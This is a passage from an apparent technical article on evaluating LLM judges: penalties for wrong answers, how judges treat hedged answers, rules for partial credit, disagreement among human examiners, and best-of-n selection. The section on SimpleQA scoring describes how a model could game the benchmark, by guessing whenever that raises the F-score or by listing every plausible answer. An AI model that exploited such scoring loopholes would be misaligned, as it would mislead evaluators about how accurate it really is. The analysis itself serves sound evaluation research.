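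A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs $p$ points and an abstention still scores 0, a guess earns $q - (1-q)p$ on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence $t$, set the penalty to

$$p = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average gain is then positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* proposes a score of this kind and notes that no model it tested would have had a positive total with a penalty of 9.

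The choice of penalty can change how models rank. The table uses results from *SimpleQA Verified* for four models from 2024 and 2025, which answered without search tools. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 | −80.2 |
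| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last on plain accuracy, third with a 1-point penalty per error, and first with a 3-point penalty. But a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than all four models' scores in the last column.

SimpleQA's official score takes a middle course. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: how many of all questions a model answers correctly, and how many of those it attempts. Adam Kalai pointed out a loophole to the benchmark's makers, which is that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises the score. In fact the threshold is usually lower. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $A$ the number of attempts and $N$ the number of questions, then

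$$F = \frac{2c}{A + N}$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator whether or not it is correct, and adds $2q$ to the numerator on average, where $q$ is the chance that it is correct. The score therefore rises on average whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. GPT-4o's F-score on SimpleQA Verified was 34.9%, so any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being correct would have raised its expected score.

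Accuracy on only the attempted questions has the opposite fault, since a model could get 100% by answering just the question it is surest of. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark report on factual accuracy, warns that this measure encourages "hedging". But its "hedging rate" and the "Hedged" column in the results of SimpleQA Verified both give the share of questions a model does not attempt, so they don't count answers like "I think it was 1953".

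None of these scores rewards a model for hedging honestly. Under SimpleQA's rules, "I think it was 1953" gets the same grade as "It was 1953", whether or not 1953 is correct. If a rule accepts any response that contains the right answer, a model can even raise its score by naming every plausible year. SimpleQA Verified changed its rule partly to ensure that listing guesses brings no benefit.

### Scoring the confidence itself

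If stated confidence is part of the answer, it is natural to score it directly. The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, does this when the confidence is a number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better.

Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, hedging makes a right answer score slightly worse and a wrong answer score much better. The answer "1953, with 60% confidence" scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it is right and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it is wrong. With 100% confidence, it would score 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

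If the model is in fact right 60% of the time when it says 60%, its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Claiming 80% in the same cases would give 0.28, and claiming 100% would give 0.40. Claiming only 50% would give 0.25. The honest figure is always the best one, because for a stated confidence $f$ and a true success rate $q$ the average works out as

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

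The first term on the right is zero only if $f$ equals $q$, and the second doesn't depend on what the model claims.

A judge that took stated confidence into account this way could still give scores that correlate well with a correctness check, provided that it also gave wrong answers credit for their hedges. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. If the judge knows the correct answers and gives each one a score of 1 minus its Brier score, its scores correlate with the check at 0.84.

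Most hedges are words, which makes them hard to score. To score "I think it was 1953", someone has to decide whether "I think" means 60% or 85%, and different readers will choose different numbers. Asking models for a percentage avoids this, but the percentages are often too high. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* asked OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence figure, and the models' accuracy was well below their stated confidence.

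### Whether judges mark hedged answers down

Researchers can test how judges react to hedging by adding a hedge to an answer and changing nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to do this. It starts from 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with an expression of certainty, such as "very confidently", and once with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". The expressions were the 20 most common of each kind in the output of language models. People then checked the rewritten answers and corrected any that sounded unnatural.

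Five judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the response, and decided whether the response was correct. The table covers GPT-4's answers, 844 right and 156 wrong. Its last two columns give the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the human labels, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Right answers passed: plain | Right answers passed: hedged | Wrong answers passed: plain | Wrong answers passed: hedged | $r$: plain | $r$: hedged |
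|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B passed 95.0% of the right answers in their plain form but only 47.8% when they contained a hedge. It also passed far fewer of the wrong answers when they were hedged. Because most of the answers were right, hedging caused the judge to reject many more additional right answers than wrong ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 87% to 54%.

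The paper concludes that hedges affect larger models less. That is true of the two Llama models but not of all the models in the table. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models available at the time, and hedges lowered its pass rate for right answers by 19 points. The older GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient.

People did not react in this way. In a control experiment, nine people judged answers to 100 of the questions, with three people assigned to each version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and the confident answers, and 87.0% on the hedged ones. With so few answers, the experiment could have missed a penalty of several points, but not a drop as large as Llama-3-8B's. The judges also had the reference answer, so they did not need to treat a hedge as a clue to whether an answer was correct.

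Some of the hedges may have sounded like refusals, though. One answer in EMBER begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character from a television series. A judge could reasonably treat this as a failure to answer, which is different from marking down "I think". It is unclear how much of the drop comes from such phrases.

In a later study, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether judges penalise hedges in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In their pilot of 80 items based on five questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 95% of the right answers without a hedge and 60% of those with one. Each group contained only 20 answers, so the counts were 19 and 12.

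Datta and Baitalik read through the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could plausibly have misread them. They rewrote the templates, added automatic quality checks and built a new set of 5,120 items from 320 questions. Half of the items were right and half wrong, and half of each group had a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The penalty for hedging disappeared on this set, with the judge passing 99.84% of the right answers without a hedge and 99.92% of those with one.

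The result does not refute EMBER. Datta and Baitalik used short, easy questions, mild hedges and a single judge, and a judge that is almost always right makes too few errors to reveal much bias. But the result does show that badly worded test items can cause a large penalty for hedging, so researchers should read the items before they attribute the penalty to the judge.

A different effect remained after the repair. Datta and Baitalik also showed the judge two answers at once and asked which was more correct, allowing ties. In 1,280 pairs, both answers were right and differed only in the hedge. The judge chose the unhedged answer in 1,276 of them and called the other four ties. But it preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged right one in only two of 1,280 pairs. When both answers were wrong, it usually declared a tie.

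EMBER also found that judge models preferred unhedged answers when comparing pairs, sometimes enough to choose a wrong answer over a right one. Llama-3-8B chose the right answer in 77.0% of pairs when neither answer was hedged, but in just 46.8% when only the right one was. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93.3% and 88.3%. A judge with this preference can also rank a system that hedges below a weaker one that doesn't.

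These comparisons matter for graded scores because a judge can show a slight preference on a scale. A judge that would pass both "It was 1953" and "I think it was 1953" might still give the first a 5 and the second a 4. Neither study tested a graded scale, so whether judges do this is an open question. If the judge of the hundred invented answers gave the correct but hedged ones a 4 instead of a 5, its correlation with the check would be 0.75 instead of 0.94.

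All the judges in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Goloburda and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-5, and their results offer some indirect evidence. A person marked 250 of the responses to single-answer questions and agreed with GPT-5 on 98.0% of them. However, the models were told to answer in one short sentence with no extra text, so the sample may have contained few hedges.

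### How often hedged answers are wrong

If a judge has no reference answer and can't determine whether the correct answer is 1953 or 1954, a hedge might be useful evidence, because a model may hedge more when it is likely to be wrong.

Sadi and colleagues measured how good this evidence is. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models without asking them to state their confidence. Each question had a clear version and a version with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the answers and noted whether each one contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

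The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge therefore carries some information, but not much, because models hedge so rarely that three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with the AUROC, which researchers also use to test uncertainty scores against correctness checks. It was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A judge model that marked down hedged answers and used no other information would give scores with a correlation of about 0.18 with correctness.

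Missing information in the questions explains little of this, because hedged answers were wrong more often even when the question was clear (about 64%, compared with 35% of unhedged answers). When a detail was missing, the models often guessed which person or place the question meant, and more than half of these answers were wrong. But they hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions (27.3%) about as often as wrong answers to clear ones (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

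The figures also depend on what counts as a hedge. The two raters at first agreed poorly on how certain the answers sounded, with a kappa of 0.498. They reached full agreement only after rereading their definitions and scoring the answers again. Those definitions put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, and counting it as a hedge might change the results. Models also differ in how often they hedge. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged fewer than 18%.

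So a judge without a reference answer has some reason to score hedged answers lower. In this sample, a reasonable estimate of the chance of being right would have been 36% for a hedged answer and 60% for an unhedged one. Once the judge has a reliable reference answer, it no longer needs hedging as a clue to correctness. If it still takes off points for hedges, it is either treating stated confidence as part of the answer or reacting to style.

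### Refusals and requests for clarification

An abstention contains no claim that could be right or wrong, so its score depends entirely on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and says "I don't know" 30 times. The check counts abstentions as failures, and the judge gives right answers a 5 and wrong ones a 1. The correlation between the two is 0.90 if the judge gives abstentions a 3, and 0.50 if it gives them a 5 for honesty. If the researchers leave the abstentions out, the correlation is 1 in both cases.

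Published studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Both SimpleQA graders have a separate grade for abstentions. Ibrahim and colleagues removed refusals before the analysis, except on a set of questions about conspiracy theories, where a refusal counted as correct. They found the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't". That search would also remove "I can't be certain, but it was 1953", a hedged answer that their judge would have passed. Goloburda and colleagues give refusals their own label if the question has an answer, but count them as successes if the question is too ambiguous to answer.

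Graders can also disagree on whether a response is an abstention. To find hard cases for *SimpleQA Verified*, the researchers ran the original grader ten times on each response, with a setting that let its verdicts vary, and then read the responses whose verdicts varied most. Many were soft refusals. For example, one question asks how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department, and the stored answer is seven. The response says that the series never gives an exact number but that he had been there for a very long time. A grader could mark this wrong, because it denies that the number is known, or not attempted, because it gives no number. The researchers added more examples of this kind to the grader's prompt.

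Human raters have trouble with abstentions as well. Sadi and colleagues used a rubric that counts a reply as an abstention if it only asks for missing information. Before the analysis, they checked their own labels against the rubric, using an AI system to flag possible errors. They had labeled many replies like "I'm not sure which team you mean" as "incorrect". They reviewed 468 replies and changed 247 labels to "abstained".

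After the correction, 52.0% of the models' attempted answers to the incomplete questions were wrong. The figure would have been 68% if the 238 relabelled replies to those questions had all counted as errors. Agreement between raters, the usual test of label quality, did not reveal the problem. The two raters had a kappa of 0.853 for correctness, and on the replies that both scored, they had made the same mistake all 19 times. A judge that treated requests for clarification as abstentions, as the rubric required, would have looked unreliable against the raters' original labels.

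Another option is to prevent abstentions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models in its own runs of *SimpleQA Verified* that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and that they should give their single best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so plain accuracy partly measured how willing each model was to guess. The models that Epoch AI retested had declined an average of 15% of the questions, and with the new instructions they declined less than 1%. The new scores are easier to compare, but they no longer show whether a model can recognise the questions it is likely to get wrong.

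## How much credit a partly correct answer deserves

Ten of the hundred invented answers are partly right. The judge gives them a 3, the check fails them, and the correlation over all hundred answers is 0.44. The correlation would fall to 0.33 if the check gave these ten half a mark, and to 0.11 if it passed them. Only the check's rule for partly correct answers differs between the three cases.

### Four rules for partial credit

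An all-or-nothing rule passes an answer only if every required part is right. It suits tasks whose parts are worth little separately. For example, a program with one fatal bug is useless even if the rest of the code is good. The test suites in SWE-bench Verified work this way, and the graders of BFF-Bench failed a response for any error. But the rule magnifies the scorer's mistakes. A single faulty test can cause a good fix to fail, and a scorer that wrongly rejects 5% of correct parts will fail about 40% of fully correct ten-part answers.

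A doctor can still use most of a diagnosis that names the right illness and the right drug but leaves out a follow-up test. Scoring by the fraction of parts that are right reflects this. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese finance exams, uses this rule for answer forms with up to about 40 blanks. A model that fills each blank correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 13% of 40-blank forms perfectly. For a model at 90%, the figure is 1.5%, so an all-or-nothing rule would make two fairly competent models look nearly useless.

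Partial-credit scores are easy to misread when they appear next to right-or-wrong scores. In JFinBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1% on a multiple-choice accountancy exam and 79.4% on a tax exam with forms and essays. The accountancy score is the share of questions the model got right, while the tax score is the average share of each answer that was right. The model may therefore have answered far fewer than 79% of the tax questions without any error.

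A weighted rubric gives some parts of an answer more points than others. If the main diagnosis is wrong, a correct list of follow-up tests doesn't help the patient much, so the diagnosis should carry most of the points. But someone has to choose the weights. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, recommends that examiners also decide in advance which "cardinal" errors should lose extra points or lower the grade, regardless of the total for the other parts. Nagl would have software add up the points, because language models make arithmetic mistakes.

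The simplest rule gives half a mark to any answer between right and wrong. The partial-credit option in UK AISI's Inspect uses this rule, but it works only with the default grading instructions. The judge only has to identify a near miss, without counting the answer's parts or weighting them. However, an answer with one small slip gets the same mark as one that barely qualifies as close.

The table applies the four rules to the question of who first reached the summit of Everest and in which year. The weighted rubric gives 40% for each climber and 20% for the year. The half-mark column assumes that the judge counts an answer as close if only one part is wrong or missing.

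| Answer | All or nothing | Fraction of parts | Weighted rubric | Half mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hillary and Tenzing, in 1954" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| "Hillary, in 1953" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| "In 1953" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |

### Two perfect scorers that disagree

Suppose each answer has $n$ parts, and each part is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two scorers judge every part correctly. One reports the fraction $F$ of parts that are right, and the other reports $A$, which is 1 if every part is right and 0 otherwise.

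The average of $F$ is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. The average of $A$ is $p^n$, the chance that all parts are right, and its variance is $p^n(1-p^n)$. Whenever $A$ is 1, $F$ is also 1, so the average of their product is $p^n$. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance (the average product of the deviations), which is $p^n - p \cdot p^n = p^n(1-p)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations and simplifying gives

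$$r = \frac{p^n(1-p)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}\; p^n(1-p^n)}} = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}}{1-p^n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and three parts, the fraction under the root is 3 × 0.2 × 0.64 / 0.488 = 0.787, and $r$ is 0.89. With ten parts, the fraction is 10 × 0.2 × 0.134 / 0.893 = 0.301, and $r$ is 0.55.

| Parts | Answers with all parts right ($p$ = 0.8) | $r$ ($p$ = 0.8) | $r$ ($p$ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
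| 1 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.77 |

So a judge and a check can have a correlation of 0.55 even if neither makes a mistake. The all-or-nothing scorer gives an answer with nine right parts the same score as an answer with none, and as the number of parts grows, more of the variation in $F$ is among answers that it fails. If a judge gives 1 for ten right parts, 0.5 for eight or nine and 0 for fewer, its correlation with the all-or-nothing verdict is higher, at 0.68.

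### When the parts depend on each other

The parts of a real answer are rarely independent, because a model that knows a topic tends to get most of the parts right. The derivation still works if $P$, the actual share of answers with every part right, replaces $p^n$, and $s_F$, the actual standard deviation of the fractions, replaces the one calculated from $p$:

$$r = \frac{1-p}{s_F}\sqrt{\frac{P}{1-P}}$$

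If all the parts of an answer are always right or wrong together, the two scorers give the same numbers and $r$ is 1. In a milder case, a model gets 95% of the parts right on half of the topics and 65% on the other half. The average is still 80%, and with ten parts $r$ rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Dependence can also lower the correlation. Suppose that out of 100 ten-part answers, 8 are entirely right, 80 have one wrong part and 12 are wrong throughout. The average is again 80%, but $r$ is only 0.20. Most of the variation in the fractions now comes from the 12 answers that are wrong throughout, and the all-or-nothing scorer gives those the same zero as the 80 with one wrong part. A researcher therefore can't assume that 0.55 is a lower limit for ten-part answers. It is better to calculate the two scores from part-by-part verdicts on the actual answers.

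Some dependence comes from the task itself, because a wrong figure in the first step of a calculation makes every later figure wrong, even if the method is sound from then on. The scoring rule must specify whether the later steps lose marks too. Nagl explains that German courts do not let law examiners count an error again in the steps that follow from it, although the examiner decides how many marks to deduct for the original error. Under that principle, a ten-step solution with a bad first step and nine sound steps built on it could earn most of the marks, whereas a grader who compares each figure with the answer key would give it almost none.

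### Marks for work built on an error

Judge models often give more credit for partly correct answers than human markers do. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems, and converted the handwriting to text. Four judge models received the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and the student's answer. They had to analyse the steps before giving a total, which the researchers compared with an expert's mark. The judges also marked 224 solutions that language models, playing the part of a student, had written for the same problems.

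| Judge | Students: exact match | Students: off by 2 or more | Models: exact match | Models: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently. A second person marked 50 of the students' answers, gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them, and was never off by two points or more. That person's average squared error was 0.18, while the judge models' ranged from 2.67 to 7.57.

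In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, which is twice the correct value, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the substitution as a major error but gave 11 points, mostly for later work that was consistent with the mistake. In another answer, the student tested only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general case, and also summed a series incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro identified both errors and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5. The expert ranked the sequence answer above the trigonometry answer and the judge ranked it below, so such leniency can lower a correlation.

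Mao and colleagues picked these two examples, along with two others, to illustrate large disagreements, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Their review of the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more is a better guide. In 26 of them, the dispute was over how many points to deduct for an error, and the judge often gave credit for work that followed from a mistake. In 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18 the dispute was over skipped steps or unusual notation. Better instructions did not fix these problems, and telling the judge to verify the solution first raised the share of marks that were off by two or more points from 28.7% to 34.8%.

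In the trigonometry case, Gemini 3 Pro applied something close to the German principle for follow-on errors, and the expert applied a stricter one, so the disagreement does not really reflect a failure to recognise wrong mathematics. Mao and colleagues also conclude that such cases have more to do with scoring policy than with detecting errors. A judge that makes this kind of mistake might do much better if it only had to list the errors and software converted them into points.

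Nagl describes a more extreme case from Poland, where a judge model graded three model-written rulings from the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The judge model had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three rulings are a tiny sample, but the result illustrates how adding up points can hide an error that should have decided the grade.

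### Answers that slightly overstate the facts

Partial credit requires a scorer to recognise answers that are nearly right, and people find this hard too. In a small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part of three-part questions separately. Models received reference material that covered some or all of the parts. For each covered part, the judge had to distinguish a correct answer from one that also added an unsupported claim. Overstating the material counted as adding a claim. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but one model's answer turned this into a flat "no".

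Mohammadi checked the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by labelling 30 parts himself in each of three rounds, without seeing its verdicts.

| Round | Rubric | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No separate verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Separate verdict for added claims | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Same, with rules for borderline cases | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |

Agreement was high when the scorers only had to decide whether the model had answered a part or held back. It fell once they also had to separate "answered" from "answered and slightly strengthened". Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributes five to his own mistakes, three to the judge's and four to cases that could go either way. In the third round, he wrongly flagged three close paraphrases as overstatements.

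The rounds used different answers, and the only human labeller had also written the rubric, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern fits Nagl's survey, which finds better agreement with yes-or-no verdicts than with partial-credit labels. Nagl warns that this is partly because coarse labels discard information. In Mohammadi's first round, for instance, both disagreements were about answers with an added claim, and the rubric had no label for such answers.

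The middle category also affected which model looked better. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as the judge of the same answers, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 25% to 56% for one model and from 26% to 41% for the other. Under Haiku, the first model had handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than the second. Under Sonnet, the second model led by 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

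### Rubric scores that track right answers

Partial credit and correctness can also go together fairly well. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding individual steps as well as the final answer. Each problem had a rubric of recommended steps, known mistakes and, sometimes, bonus items for elegant methods. GPT-OSS-20B judged whether each item applied. On 664 items from 100 solutions, it agreed with two of the researchers 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76).

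Xie and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on the same 100 solutions with whether each final answer was correct. They report point-biserial correlations, which are Pearson's $r$ when one of the two scores has only two values.

| Rubric items | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | $r$ with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps completed | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Known mistakes made | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
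| Bonus items earned | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.62 between the fraction of rubric items a solution meets and a right-or-wrong check is strong, but the design helped to produce it. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, so the items tend to separate the two. The rubric score and the check also partly measure the same thing. In both example rubrics that Xie and colleagues print, the last recommended step includes the correct final result, so a solution that gets the result wrong will normally miss that item too.

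The judge's task was also easier than in RealMath-Eval. It answered yes or no for each item instead of choosing a total, and it read solutions written by a model instead of by students. Either difference could explain why its verdicts look better. Its verdicts probably still contain some lenient errors, like those of Zhu's judge.

In a larger sample from the same project, a judge checked each step of about 1,000 solutions, with instructions to assume that the earlier steps were right. Half of the 388 solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step. Of the 609 solutions with an incorrect final answer, only 18 had no wrong step, but half of all the steps in those 609 were right. The correlation between "every step is right" and "the final answer is right" is 0.56. Both rules are all-or-nothing, so their disagreement shows that a score depends on what is counted as a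 part, as well as on how the parts are added up.

### One answer with marks of 1, 7 and 8

Each study so far has treated one set of marks as true. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a true set always exists. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. Twenty-six judge models also marked the essays, using the same question, model answer and official grading regulation.

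The regulation bases the score on both whether the conclusion matches the model answer and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. An incorrect conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, so a scorer who follows the regulation exactly will sometimes rank a wrong answer above a right one, whereas a check of the conclusion alone would rank the right one higher.

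On a question about a company director's authority, three of the essays reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for that omission. The table shows the marks from the examiners (A, B and C) and from three of the judges.

| Essay | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
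| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six raters noticed that the section was missing from the first essay. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while B and C still considered the reasoning good. Examiner A is not simply a harsh marker, because A averaged 5.5 on the other 12 essays, compared with about 6.2 for B and C. On the ten essays that answered the other two questions, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the three judges did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for several raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for both groups.

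A common way to get one gold label is to average the examiners' marks. For the first essay, that gives 5.3, so the three judges look almost perfect because they gave 5.5 or 6. But no examiner thought the reasoning was merely acceptable. If A's mark were the gold label, the judges' scores would be about 4.5 points too high, and if C's were, they would be at least 2 points too low. Whether the essay passes also depends on the examiner, since the usual pass mark is about half.

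None of the 26 judges consistently marked these three essays as low as A did, and 22 gave average marks in or near the range that B and C used. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that agreement among judges can reflect a shared preference for the majority's view, and that researchers who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel will automatically favour that view. Three essays on one legal point can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a judge can agree closely with other judges while missing a reading that a qualified examiner holds.

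One of the examiners may still have been wrong. A higher authority could rule that an answer without the deciding section fails, which would make A's mark correct. Until then, there may be no single true score. According to Nagl, German law accepts something similar, since each examiner must apply the same standards to every script but different examiners don't have to use the same marking scheme.

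### Accepting several marks or tightening the rubric

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes asking human raters for a *response set*, meaning every option they find reasonable. It compares this with the usual method, which it calls forced choice, where raters must choose a single option. If the instructions leave room for both "yes" and "no", a rater giving a response set can select both. Forced choice loses this information, so two raters who find both answers defensible may pick different ones and appear to disagree when they don't.

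The Thai examiners each gave one mark, so we don't know whether A would have accepted a 7 as reasonable. If A would have, the examiners differed only in which reasonable mark they preferred, and a judge that gave a 7 would have made no mistake. If A would have accepted only a 0 or a 1, the examiners disagreed about which marks were reasonable, and a judge's 5.5 might be unacceptable to all of them despite being close to their average.

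With response sets, a rater who ticks nearly every option makes nearly every judge look correct, so a vague rubric could improve a judge's results. Response sets also don't produce a grade, which a student sitting an exam needs.

Nagl would make the rubric more specific instead. He recommends that examiners write criteria for each task before they start marking, with separate scoring paths for defensible alternative solutions and a stated rule for follow-on errors. If they find a gap during marking, they should add a rule and apply it to every script it affects. For the Thai question, such a rule could cap the points for a correct conclusion that omits the deciding section. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points without a scoring scheme and 2.94 in a group that had one.

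That is a large improvement, but a spread of almost three points remains. Mohammadi's added rules for borderline cases also left agreement well below its level in the first round. A rule can also make examiners consistent without making them right. If the Bar Council adopted B and C's view, A would have to give the first essay a 7, whether or not the omission ruins the argument.

The two proposals work better together than apart for testing a judge model. Researchers can use response sets from a small sample to find where raters hold incompatible views, which is where a new rule is worth writing. If nobody has the authority to choose between the views, researchers can report the judge's correlation with each examiner separately. In the Thai study, the marks of examiners B and C correlated at 0.75 with each other, while A's correlated with theirs at only 0.52 on average, so no judge could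 have matched all three closely.

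## What a weak correlation means for each use of the judge

How much a weak correlation matters depends on whether people use the judge's scores to choose the best of several answers to one prompt, to rank systems, or to estimate a system's accuracy. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 can rank systems correctly, while one with a correlation of nearly 0.5 can be useless for choosing between answers.

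### Choosing between answers to one prompt

In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and the user gets the one that the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them written under different instructions) and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset included a reference score between 0 and 1 for each.

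Over all the responses, the judge's marks and the reference scores correlated at 0.47. Landesberg found that the judge's choices achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that would come from always picking the response with the highest reference score. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

The correlation looks better than the choices because it mixes two kinds of agreement. Any score can be split into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Let $B_J$ and $B_R$ be the shares of the variance in the judge's marks and the reference scores that lie between prompts, and $W_J$ and $W_R$ the shares that lie within them. Then

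$$r = \sqrt{B_J B_R}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_J W_R}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in the marks and 81% in the reference scores lay between prompts, and that the correlation within prompts was 0.27. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages. Agreement about prompts contributes 0.41 of the overall 0.47, and agreement about responses to the same prompt contributes only 0.06. The choice between candidates depends entirely on agreement about responses, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

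The table compares GPT-5 with two imaginary judges. The first gives every response the average of GPT-5's marks for that prompt. The second perfectly tracks the differences between responses to the same prompt, but its prompt averages are unrelated to the reference. Its marks vary between and within prompts in the same proportions as GPT-5's.

| Judge | $r$ between prompts | $r$ within prompts | Overall $r$ | Gain captured |
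|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Same mark for all responses to a prompt | 0.53 | undefined | 0.48 | 0% |
| Perfect within prompts only | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 100% |

So you can infer almost nothing from the overall correlation about how well a judge chooses. Landesberg proves more generally that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any share of the gain.

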